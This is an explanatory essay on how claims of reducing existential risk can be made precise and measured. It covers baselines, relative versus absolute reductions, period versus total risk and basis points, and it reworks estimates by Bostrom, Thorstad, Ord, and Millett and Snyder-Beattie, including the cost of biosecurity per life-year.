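# Defining and measuring a significant reduction in existential risk

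## What a claim about reducing existential risk has to specify

Existential risk is the probability that, within a stated period, humanity goes extinct or suffers another disaster that permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. Commonly cited dangers include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence, extreme climate change and asteroid impacts. Some philosophers argue that lowering this probability is among the most valuable things anyone can do, because a catastrophe would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow. Some grantmakers and researchers act on that argument and compare projects by how much risk each would remove.

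People often say that a treaty, a research programme or a career "would significantly reduce existential risk", but nobody can check that claim as stated. Suppose a space agency could halve the chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question posted on an online forum for effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about one in a million for that chance. The agency's plan would therefore cut the asteroid risk by half, and lower the chance that humanity ends this century by about one in two million. Two people who agree on every fact about the plan can still disagree about whether that reduction is significant.

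Anyone who wants the sentence to be checkable has to settle seven things:

1. which event counts as the catastrophe;
2. the period in which it might happen;
3. the baseline, meaning the level of risk if nobody takes the action;
4. whether the reduction is a fraction of that baseline or a number of percentage points;
5. whether the effect stops at the end of the period or carries on;
6. what would have happened instead of the action;
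7. whose probability it is.

### The event

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both men use "existential risk" for the threat itself, but reducing it by some amount only makes sense if the phrase means the probability that the catastrophe happens.

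Extinction is the plainest example of an existential catastrophe, but humanity could suffer such a catastrophe and survive. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes three ways this could happen: a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, or a change in climate permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Extinction is itself a catastrophe only if it comes early, since the eventual heat death of the universe makes it certain at some date. Even early extinction need not be catastrophic. On Greaves's account, nothing terrible would have happened if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a different species that went on living well.

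The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as endurable, though either would be horrible. The forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* also excludes a collapse of civilisation that is less than global. How large a loss of potential counts as "drastic" remains disputed; Greaves would accept a threshold of 90% or of 50%.

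Whether a project reduces risk can depend on which event the claim is about. A well-stocked bunker might lower the chance of extinction but do nothing for the chance that the survivors ever rebuild. A safeguard against permanent dictatorship could reduce existential risk without making extinction less likely. Yet writers often set figures for different events side by side. The *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) warns that most of the estimates in each category are not of exactly the same thing, since some concern existential catastrophe and others extinction alone. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, partly to keep his models simple and partly because many of the estimates he examines do the same. He says readers may take his conclusions to be about extinction only.

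### The period, the baseline and the alternative

In an interview for the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, Ord estimated the chance that humanity does not survive the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, a personal estimate that many later writers have used as their starting level. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, gives the same 1 in 6 as the risk by 2100, a period about twenty years shorter. This difference matters because, if the risk were spread evenly over the hundred years, the risk in the first eighty would be only 13.6%. That is three percentage points below the full figure, and few projects could hope to reduce risk by that much.

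A published estimate may also already include the effect of the work being evaluated, in which case it can't serve as the baseline. Ord's figure of 1 in 6 allows for the substantial efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. Without them, he would have put the risk closer to 2 in 6 than to 1 in 6. For the kind of work he already expected, 1 in 6 is therefore roughly the risk after the work is done. A commenter on the *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* page faced this problem when trying to value the existing community of about a hundred researchers. The commenter proposed taking the risk in a world without those researchers and subtracting the risk in the actual world. Ord's 1 in 6 could serve as the risk in the actual world, but for the world without them the commenter had only a guess, which was that they would be at least twice as worried about AI.

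That subtraction shows why a claim has to state its comparison case. If another funder would have paid for the same research, the grant removed no risk, however good the research was. The same commenter asks how many of the researchers would have carried on without the money. If many would have, the estimate could be much lower.

A claim also has to specify whether its baseline covers one hazard or all of them. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 this century, so eliminating it would reduce total existential risk by at most a tenth of a percentage point, or ten basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). By his figures, a perfect asteroid defence would reduce the total by at most a hundredth of one basis point.

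Risk from other sources further limits how much a project can reduce overall risk. If a project eliminates a 1% risk from engineered pandemics and nothing else threatens humanity, overall risk falls from 1% to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. If other, independent hazards are 99% likely to cause catastrophe anyway, the same project lowers overall risk from 99.01% to 99%, a reduction of one basis point. In both cases, the chance of survival grows by about a hundredth of what it was, which is one reason some people prefer to report that proportion.

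### Whose probability

Greaves distinguishes several things that "probability" might mean here. A subjective credence is how strongly a particular person believes something. An evidential probability is how strongly the evidence available to that person at that time supports it. An objective chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on anyone's information. Greaves interprets President Kennedy as meaning something like an objective chance when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

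Credences alone are a poor measure of existential risk. Greaves observes that a bad day, or even a tingle in the little finger, might make someone much more pessimistic about humanity's future when nothing in the world has got worse. Evidential probabilities are a better measure, but they can mislead in a subtler way. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that secret technology has already made impossible to overthrow, while the population still hopes for liberation. If people learn the truth, the evidential probability of permanent disaster rises sharply, even though the discovery did not cause the disaster.

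The same thing can happen with good news. An astronomer who searches the sky and finds nothing on a collision course has lowered the evidential probability of an impact without changing the path of any object. The search may still be worth funding, because it would have allowed a response if the astronomer had found a threat. But a claim to have *reduced* risk should mean that the action makes catastrophe less likely to occur.

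### Relative and absolute reductions

"A 10% reduction" can mean either a relative or an absolute reduction, and Thorstad's 2023 paper defines both. If the starting risk is r, a relative reduction by the fraction f lowers it to (1 − f) × r, while an absolute reduction by f lowers it to r − f.

If the baseline risk is 1 in 6, or 16.7%, a relative reduction of 10% lowers it by about 1.7 percentage points, to 15.0%. That is less than the three-point difference between ending the period after eighty years and ending it after a hundred. An absolute reduction of 10 percentage points lowers the risk to 6.7%, which removes three fifths of the existential risk humanity faces this century.

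A reader who sees only "10%" learns little without knowing the baseline risk, r. Multiplying a relative reduction by r converts it to percentage points, so the relative and absolute readings of "10%" differ by a factor of 1/r. That factor is six when the baseline is 1 in 6. For asteroids, with a baseline of one in a million, it is a million, and an absolute reduction of 10 percentage points is impossible because the total risk is smaller than that.

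A claim that specifies all seven things might be that, compared with a world in which nobody else funds it, this programme lowers the probability of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from 16.7% to 15.0%, on the evidence now available, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. This is clumsy and may well be false, but a critic could tell which parts to dispute.

### From one century to the whole future

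Surviving this century is worth much more if humanity also survives the centuries after it. This is where period risk and total risk part company. Period risk is the chance of existential catastrophe within one period, usually a century, given that humanity reaches the start of it. Total risk is the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in some stated long future; Thorstad and others call it cumulative risk. If the period risk r is the same in each of N centuries, humanity has to get through all of them, which it does with probability (1 − r)^N. So:

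total risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

A constant risk of 1% per century gives a total risk of 9.6% over ten centuries and 63% over a hundred. At 1 in 6 per century, the total risk is 84% over ten centuries, and the chance of surviving a hundred is about one in 83 million. A constant risk that looks tolerable for any one century makes an existential catastrophe almost certain over enough centuries. If the risk changes from century to century, the total risk is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each century.

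Under the formula, the gain in survival probability also depends heavily on how long a reduction in risk lasts. If the risk is 1 in 6 in each of ten centuries, humanity has a 16.2% chance of surviving all ten. A relative cut of 10% in the first century's risk alone raises that chance to 16.5%. The same cut in all ten centuries raises it to 19.7%, a gain about eleven times as large. Thorstad (2022) grants that institutions founded today might hold down risk for several centuries, but doubts that they or their descendants would still do so millions of years from now.

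For an action that affects only the present century, a simple identity connects the two kinds of risk. Let r be the risk this century, and let q be the later-survival chance, meaning the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all later periods given that humanity survives this one. The chance of surviving the whole future is then (1 − r) × q. Now remove a fraction f of this century's risk. The risk becomes (1 − f) × r, and the chance of surviving the whole future becomes:

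(1 − (1 − f) × r) × q = (1 − r + f × r) × q

Subtract the old chance from the new one and a single term is left:

gain in the chance of surviving the whole future = f × r × q

Suppose f is 10%, r is 1 in 6 and q is 0.5. The action then raises the chance of surviving the whole future from 41.67% to 42.50%, so total risk falls by 0.83 percentage points, or 83 basis points. The same project can therefore be described as a 10% reduction in this century's risk or as a reduction of less than one percentage point in total risk.

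A small q greatly reduces the gain. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century for ten centuries in all, q would be 0.19 and the gain 0.32 points. If it stayed there for a hundred centuries, the gain would be about one chance in four billion. The same product appears in what Thorstad (2022) calls the "crucial factor". There, q is the chance of surviving the dangerous centuries that remain before humanity reaches safety, and Thorstad multiplies the product by the value of the safe future that follows.

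The identity holds only if the action does not change q. An action might lower q by postponing a danger instead of removing it, or by leaving the survivors slightly worse placed to survive later dangers. In the example above, if the action also lowered q from 0.50 to 0.49, the chance of surviving the whole future would be 41.65%, slightly lower than without the action.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which number to report. Some report the percentage points removed from total risk, f × r × q, because they care more about whether humanity ever suffers the catastrophe than about the century in which it strikes. Others, including Thorstad, prefer the fraction f removed from one century's risk, because people alive now have some influence over their own century and very little over distant ones. Still others measure the share of the future's value that an action saves,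 because existential catastrophes can differ in how much of that value they destroy.

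## Counting percentage points of total risk

The case for stating reductions in percentage points of total risk rests on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the future is worth V if humanity avoids existential catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't. If total risk is R, the expected value of the future is (1 − R) × V. An action that lowers total risk by d raises this to (1 − R + d) × V, so the action is worth d × V, whatever R is. Lowering total risk from 90% to 89% is therefore worth exactly as much as lowering it from 2% to 1%, even though the second change halves the risk and the first reduces it only slightly in relative terms.

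Funders can therefore compare very different projects on one scale without knowing V, because the same V multiplies every project's d. The fraction of a hazard that a project removes is a much worse guide to how much good it does. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reprints Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 1 in 10,000 for all natural hazards together and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. On those figures, removing a tenth of the pandemic risk does over thirty times as much good as eliminating every natural hazard.

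Reductions in percentage points can also be added together. If a funder pays to cut the risk from 20% to 19%, and then from 19% to 16%, the total reduction is four points. Relative reductions can't be added this way, since halving a risk twice removes three quarters of it.

All of this treats existential catastrophes as equally bad. The forum's reference entry *Total existential risk* also assumes that specific risks differ in probability but not in severity when it compares them by their contribution to the total. Some philosophers doubt that survival has a single value V.

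### Bostrom's two estimates

Bostrom used percentage points this way in 2003, when he asked whether someone who wants to maximise total well-being should try to speed technology up or make it safer. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding supercluster of galaxies forfeits the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, though, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what humanity could have, while a catastrophe forfeits all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If value builds up evenly over a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it.

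Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put the argument in terms of lives. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people throughout. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8, so removing that much risk is worth:

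10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred million lives, for a reduction far too small for anyone to detect.

Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both gives him 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if that number has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs multiply out to 10^50 × 10^-20, or 10^30, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't affect a choice between two ways of reducing existential risk, because V is the same for both.

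More importantly, the calculation 10^16 × 10^-8 is correct only if the 10^-8 is subtracted from total risk, so that humanity survives for the whole billion years. Removing 10^-8 from this century's risk gains less, because humanity might still be destroyed later. Bostrom says that anyone valuing a reduction has to estimate the chance of later ruin. He thinks that chance may be low for a technologically mature civilisation, partly because a disaster on one planet couldn't destroy a humanity with self-sustaining colonies in space. But his conservative estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, and so has no such colonies. Thorstad, who also reads the claim as one about total risk, objects that people alive today control very little of that risk.

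### Basis points as a working unit

Few projects could plausibly lower existential risk by a whole percentage point, so people who compare projects often count in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. In *.01% Fund* (2022), a post on the effective altruism forum, a researcher named Linch proposed a fund to give early money to projects that could, if everything went well, lower existential risk by at least one basis point. Linch complained that grant applications at the time rarely had a clear account of how success would reduce risk, and never included a numerical estimate. Linch was also willing to consider some projects worth only a "microdoom", a probability of one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point.

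To estimate a project's risk reduction, the fund's assessors would have started from estimates such as Ord's and then examined the applicant's model of how much risk the project could remove. In an example from the discussion, a hazard has a 3% chance of causing catastrophe and a project removes 5% of that risk, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points, or 15 basis points. One reader, unsure of the unit, asked whether "0.01%" meant 0.01 percentage points, and Linch confirmed that it did.

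Linch also considered the worry that applicants would exaggerate so much that the funded projects would together claim to have saved ten Earths. Basis points make this easy to spot, because if the claimed reductions add up to more than the baseline risk, either somebody has exaggerated or two projects are taking credit for removing the same risk. Linch never tested this with the fund, and by September 2022 had no plans to start it.

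Ord's estimates cover the next hundred years, so a project scored against them removes basis points from this century's risk. To find the effect on total risk, one must multiply by q, the chance of later survival. Many people skip that step. 80,000 Hours suggests that $100 billion of spending could reduce existential threats "by over 1% over the next century". It then treats this as one percentage point, which would save about 100 million of the ten billion people it expects to be alive. If this century's risk were 3%, which it treats as a likely minimum, one percentage point would be a third of that risk. The calculation works for people alive today, who gain from a safer century whatever happens afterwards. But 80,000 Hours also says that counting future generations makes the work more effective by orders of magnitude, because civilisation might last for millions of years, though it admits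 to being unsure. If q is only one in a thousand, taking a percentage point off this century's risk reduces total risk by a tenth of a basis point.

Leaving out q does no harm when a funder compares two projects that affect only this century's risk, because the same q multiplies both. But it can badly mislead a funder who compares such a project with distributing malaria nets, or with a project that would also make later centuries safer.

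### When other dangers are high

A project's score in basis points also depends on dangers it does not address. A commenter on the page for *.01% Fund* gave the earlier example of a project that gains 100 basis points in an otherwise safe world, but only one when other risks stand at 99%.

Another reader was puzzled by this, so the commenter added dates to the example. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of ending humanity in 2030, and AI has a 99% chance of ending it in 2040 if anyone is still alive. Humanity survives both with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If the project prevents the pandemic, that probability rises to 0.01. In 99 of every 100 futures where the project saves humanity from the pandemic, AI ends humanity ten years later.

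The commenter preferred to report the proportional gain in the chance of survival, meaning the new chance divided by the old one, minus one. Let h be the risk that the project eliminates and s the chance of surviving everything else. The project raises the chance of survival from s × (1 − h) to s. That is a gain of s × h in absolute terms, which shrinks as other risks grow. The ratio of the new chance to the old is 1/(1 − h), and s has cancelled. For a project that eliminates a 1% risk, the two measures compare as follows:

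| Risk from other sources | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Basis points gained | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 100% | 100 | 1.01% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 50% | 50 | 1.01% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 10% | 10 | 1.01% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 1% | 1 | 1.01% |

The commenter thought this measure was attractive because people with very different views can use the same number. A biosecurity researcher who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity and one who thinks it almost certainly won't can agree that a project improves the odds by 1.01%, but they would never agree on how many basis points that is. Linch found the point reasonable and possibly important, but had chosen absolute basis points partly for simplicity and partly to make comparison with other funders easier.

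Basis points are convenient, but a better reason to use them is that they track how much good a project does. If a catastrophe would destroy value V, a project that gains one basis point does a hundredth as much good as one that gains a hundred. A donor deciding between pandemic prevention and malaria nets should give less weight to preventing the pandemic if something else is almost certain to kill everyone soon afterwards. The proportional gain leaves out these other risks by design.

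Proportional gains are easier to combine when projects deal with separate hazards. *Universal Doomsday* (2013), a paper on the survival prospects of civilisations, states that when threats are independent, the fraction of civilisations that survive all of them is the product of the fractions that survive each one. The logarithms of those fractions therefore add. If one project raises the chance of surviving one hazard by a proportional 1%, and another raises the chance of surviving a second hazard by 2%, the chance of surviving both rises by 3.02% (1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302), whichever project comes first.

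Risk reductions measured in basis points can be added together only if each project is scored against the risk remaining after the previous projects. If two independent hazards each have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, humanity has a 25% chance of surviving both. Eliminating either one alone adds 25 percentage points to that chance, but eliminating both adds 75 rather than 50. The discrepancy hardly matters when the risks are small. With hazards of 1% and 2%, the separate gains add up to 2.96 points and the joint gain is 2.98.

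People seem to find this multiplication hard. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a higher overall chance of survival (9% × 40% = 3.6%) than raising the 40% to 80% (4% × 80% = 3.2%), although the second improvement looks far better. When Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked experimental participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, the participants spread their money more evenly than was optimal and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The researchers suggest that decision-makers should compare complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, instead of judging projects one at a time.

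How much this matters in practice depends on how dangerous the world is. A commenter on Elga's summary of the study pointed out that the three hazards in its illustration together left humanity with less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when humanity is at least 90% likely to survive each hazard. If the chances of surviving two hazards are 90% and 99%, a small increase in the 90% chance raises the overall chance of survival only 1.1 times as much as an equal increase in the 99% chance.

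The proportional gain in the chance of survival is the right measure for trading safety against anything that has value only if humanity survives. Let S be the chance of survival and V the value of the future if humanity survives. Making that future better by a fraction g raises expected value by S × g × V, while lowering total risk by d raises it by d × V. The two are equal when g = d/S, which is the proportional gain. At a 50% chance of survival, lowering risk by one percentage point is worth as much as making the whole surviving future 2% better. Bostrom's exchange rate between risk and delay shifts in the same way, because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. At the same 50% chance, one percentage point would be worth a delay of 20 million years, not 10 million.

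For an action that affects only this century, the later-survival chance q also cancels, so the proportional gain is f × r/(1 − r). Removing 10% of a 1-in-6 risk improves humanity's chance of surviving the whole future by 2%, however dangerous later centuries are. This measure is convenient for people who disagree about the far future, but it can make a hopeless situation look promising. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million would be a proportional gain of 100%, but would lower total risk by only a hundredth of a basis point.

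## Counting the fraction removed from one century's risk

Thorstad prefers to measure risk reduction as the fraction removed from one century's risk, rather than as percentage points of total risk, because people alive today have little control over distant centuries. He defends this choice by reworking Bostrom's claim about reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point and an earlier estimate of the cost of saving lives through biosecurity.

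### What a gain of one in a hundred million requires

Bostrom's hundred million lives depend on raising humanity's chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, by 10^-8. Whatever that chance was before, it must be at least 10^-8 afterwards. Thorstad asks how safe each century would have to be. If the risk r is the same in every century:

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10^-8

Taking natural logarithms turns the power into a multiplication. The logarithm of 10^-8 is −18.42, and for a very small r the logarithm of 1 − r is almost exactly −r, so:

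10,000,000 × r = 18.42

r = 1.84 × 10^-6

The risk can therefore be no higher than about two in a million per century. Thorstad's 2023 working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, which is slightly too low, since the chance of lasting the billion years at that rate would be eleven times the required level. The error hardly matters, because estimates of the current risk are so much higher. Ord's is 1 in 6, and the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford was 19%. Reducing the risk from 19% to two in a million means dividing it by about 100,000, and it would then have to stay that low for ten million centuries.

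So on this model, a reduction that sounds negligible is an enormous change. Percentages, including the fraction that Thorstad prefers, convey changes this large badly. A 99% cut divides a risk by 100, while a 99.999% cut divides it by 100,000.

Constant risk also limits what anyone could achieve by acting on this century alone. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk r raises the chance of surviving the whole future by f × r × q, where q is the chance of surviving all later centuries. A higher r leaves more risk to remove now, but if every century is equally dangerous, it also lowers q. Over ten million centuries, r × q peaks at 3.7 × 10^-8, when r is one in ten million. Even then, an action would have to remove 27% of this century's risk to raise the chance of survival by Bostrom's 10^-8.

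### If the risk changes over time

All of this depends on the risk being constant. Eevee and Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, posted a shorter version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader named Dan Keys asked what the figure of roughly one in a million represented. He wrote that it could be an average of ten million different risks, an assumption that every century is equally dangerous, or the level of risk in the first safe century.

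It is correct as an average (strictly, one has to average the logarithms). But we can infer almost nothing about any one century from an average over ten million of them. Humanity could face a 20% risk in each of the next 82 centuries, then become perfectly safe, and still have slightly more than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting the full billion years.

Keys preferred to divide the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years, and that people today can affect only the first stage. To raise the overall chance by 10^-8, they have to raise the 1% to 1.01%, because 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 10^-8. That removes about a ten-thousandth of the risk in the next thousand years. Although Keys's numbers are very pessimistic, his example doesn't require people to make the world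 a hundred thousand times safer.

Joe Benton, another reader, imagined ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer period, then divided the benefit by twenty because he was far from sure that the future would look like this. If the risk is 1 in 6 in each dangerous century and almost zero afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching the safer period by 0.32 percentage points. Dividing by twenty leaves 1.6 basis points, which is still 16,000 times Bostrom's 10^-8.

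Ord made a similar objection on the forum page for Thorstad's paper. He agreed that a species can last a billion years only if its risk averages about one in a billion per year, and he pointed out that risks that low do occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. But he denied that the action under discussion has to bring the risk down that far. If risk has some chance of falling for other reasons, a project that gets humanity through this century preserves that chance. He thought even a one-in-a-million chance of such a fall would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and his own estimate was much higher.

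If q is one in a million, raising the chance of surviving the whole billion years by 10^-8 requires cutting this century's risk by a full percentage point. On Bostrom's figures, that cut would be worth a hundred million future lives, roughly the number of living people it would save in expectation. Cutting this century's risk by only 10^-8 would be worth a hundred future lives. Ord's reply therefore shows that future people can matter a great deal even if long-term survival is very unlikely, but not that tiny reductions in this century's risk are worth a hundred million lives, which would require q to be close to one.

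In reply to Keys, Thorstad accepted that a constant rate is a poor approximation when risk varies a lot between centuries. He added that using the average overstates the future's value, because a catastrophe that comes early destroys more than one that comes late. That is true, but the value of the future and the value of reducing risk now can move in opposite directions. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of lasting the billion years. If all the danger lies in this century, removing a tenth of it adds five percentage points to that chance. If the same total danger is spread evenly over ten million centuries, this century's share is about seven in a hundred million, and removing a tenth of that adds about 3.5 in a billion. The first future is worth less, because the catastrophe would come at the start, but people alive now can raise its chance of survival by over ten million times as much.

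Thorstad's more important reply was that a low future rate of risk needs an argument. He complained that effective altruists are often quick to build a model and assign it a probability, when the probability itself needs defending. On a common view, technology causes most existential risk and is advancing rapidly, so it is not obvious why the risk should fall. But a rate that stays at 20% for thousands of years needs an argument too. Ord thought persistent high risk was the more contentious assumption. Another participant in the discussion of Thorstad's paper asked Ord why, calling this the central point of disagreement.

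### Reworking the cost of biosecurity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated how much it would cost to save a year of life by making a biological catastrophe less likely to end humanity. They used this formula:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme, $250 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suppose this would be enough to bring human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and maintain them for a century. R is the fraction of the risk this would remove. The World Bank expected better health systems to prevent at least 20% of pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume only 1% for existential risks, since anyone trying to end humanity would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment. L is the number of life-years that extinction would destroy, which is 10^16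 for a population of ten billion lasting roughly another million years.

N is the expected number of such catastrophes per century, and it is much the hardest of the four to estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three methods:

- The 2008 Oxford conference produced median estimates of 0.05% for extinction by natural pandemic before 2100 and 2% for extinction by engineered pandemic, so they let N range from 0.0005 to 0.02.
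- An earlier risk assessment gave a yearly chance that research on dangerous pathogens would cause a pandemic. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. N then comes out between 1.6 × 10^-6 and 8 × 10^-5.
- The death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks follow a pattern in which very large events are rare but not vanishingly so. Extrapolating that pattern to attacks that kill more than five billion people puts N between 5 × 10^-5 and 1.4 × 10^-4.

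By the conference figures, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. Rich countries typically consider anything under $100,000 reasonable for a year of healthy life.

Thorstad objects that L is far too large. It supposes that if humanity escapes this one biological catastrophe, it will go on to enjoy the full million years, when many other things could destroy it first. He therefore introduces a constant total risk r per century, of which b is biological. Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century, so the expected number of future life-years is:

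10^12 × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + ...]

The sum has 10,000 terms, one for each century. At the risk levels he considers, the later terms are so small that the total is almost exactly 10^12 × (1 − r)/r. Cutting biological risk by 1% in every century lowers r to r − 0.01b, and subtracting the old total from the new one gives:

added life-years = 10^12 × 0.01b / (r × (r − 0.01b))

With a total risk of 20% and a biological risk of 2%, the programme adds about five billion life-years at $50 each. With a biological risk of 0.5%, each life-year costs $200.

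This version is still too generous, because it credits a single payment of $250 billion with reducing biological risk in all 10,000 centuries. Thorstad reads that assumption into the original model, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that the money buys one century of protection. His next version, in which the programme affects only this century, is the fairer comparison:

added life-years = 10^12 × 0.01b / r

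The price per life-year is now between $250 and $1,000.

The upper figures in both of Thorstad's versions should be ten times higher. His table gives the lowest conference estimate of biological risk as 0.005, where the original has 0.0005. With the right number, the top of the range is $2,000 if the programme helps in every century and $10,000 if it helps only in this one. Applying his formulas to the original ranges gives these costs per life-year:

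| Basis for the biological risk | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, benefit in every century | Total risk 20%, benefit this century only | Total risk 1%, benefit this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125–5 | $50–2,000 | $250–10,000 | $25–500 |
| Pathogen research | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $62,500–3.1 million | $3,100–156,000 |
| Wars and terrorism | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $36,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

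(In the last column, the survey's highest estimate of biological risk comes down from 2% to 1%, because biological risk can't exceed total risk.)

For comparison, Thorstad uses figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which imply that the best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. If total risk is 20% per century and the biosecurity programme helps only in this century, it costs more than $100 per year of life on every estimate. A government that pays up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life might still want the programme on the survey figures, but a donor would do better to buy malaria nets.

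### How long a future the estimate needs

Almost all of the increase in cost comes from assuming a shorter future. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last five centuries, counting this one, if it gets through this century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed ten thousand. Making the future 2,000 times shorter raises the cost of a life-year from 12.5 cents to $250.

Thorstad calls this second mistake "ignoring background risk". The background risk that matters most here is the risk in later centuries, including biological risk. Other dangers in the same century as the pandemic, such as nuclear war or AI, matter much less. A 20% chance that one of them would kill everyone this century would reduce the programme's benefit by only about a fifth. Ord said in his comments on Thorstad's paper that he could not see how this mistake was very different from the first one,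 and the arithmetic supports his view.

The whole dispute can be reduced to one number. Let D be the number of centuries humanity can expect, counting this one, if it survives this one. The cost per life-year is then:

$250 billion / (10^12 × 0.01 × b × D) = $25 / (b × D)

Someone who is unsure about the future can find D by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose humanity has a chance p of lasting 10,000 centuries if it survives this one, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20% per century. On the highest survey estimate, with b at 2%, the programme matches the $100 benchmark if p is a little under one in a thousand. On the lowest survey estimate, p has to be about 5%. On the estimates based on wars and terrorism, the required p is between 18% and 50%. On the lowest estimate from pathogen research, the programme costs $1,600 per life-year even if the long future is certain, so no value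 of p meets the benchmark.

A modest chance of long-term safety therefore restores much of the original result, but in most cases a tiny chance isn't enough. This matters for *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), in which the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that humanity can reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys it on the way. Together these make reducing risk a hundred times less valuable than if long-term safety were guaranteed. He thinks a factor of a hundred hardly matters when the future might contain 10^52 people.

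With a future of only a million years, it matters a lot. If p is 1%, the programme costs between $12 and $480 per life-year on the survey figures and between $1,700 and $4,800 on the figures from wars and terrorism. Bentham's Bulldog comes out ahead in the comparison because he assumes a much larger future. Ord reasons similarly on a smaller scale, observing that a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus is worth 1.25 million years on average, which is more than the million years behind the figure of 10^16.

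Bentham's Bulldog argues that Thorstad could avoid this result only if the probability of a huge future fell in proportion to its size. Anyone who even slightly doubts this should give some weight to the possibility that the probability falls more slowly, and then huge futures dominate the average. He adds that even a civilisation that destroyed itself within 10,000 years might first create enormous value, for instance by running many happy digital minds.

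Two commenters on Bentham's Bulldog's post were unpersuaded. Arepo argued that larger promised rewards usually do come with lower expected payoffs in ordinary life, and saw no reason why astronomical ones should be different. The commenter mhendric thought the post's reply might succeed but changed the argument for reducing existential risk. The original argument required a dangerous technology and a large future population. The new one also requires a technology that could eliminate nearly all other risks, and mhendric expected many funders to find it much less attractive.

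Ord thought the estimates of the future's length might be about right as averages, but that most of the average comes from a few extremely long futures with low probabilities. People who don't want such remote possibilities to decide what they do are objecting to maximising expected value, and they could still object even if Thorstad's critics were right about every number.

Thorstad argues that a third mistake in these estimates is to count the people a planet or galaxy could support, when demographers expect the human population to shrink. If he is right, each century humanity survives is worth less than the models imply.

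A footnote in Thorstad's paper raises a further objection, which may be among the paper's most useful points. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate biological risk and the length of the future separately and then multiply them, but a world with high biological risk is likely to have a short future. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with a biological risk of 2% per century and an expected future of five centuries, the other with a risk of 0.02% and an expected future of ten thousand centuries. The product of risk and length, b × D, is 0.1 in the first world and 2 in the second, so its average is 1.05. Multiplying the average risk by the average length instead gives about 50, which makes the programme look 48 times as cost-effective as it is.

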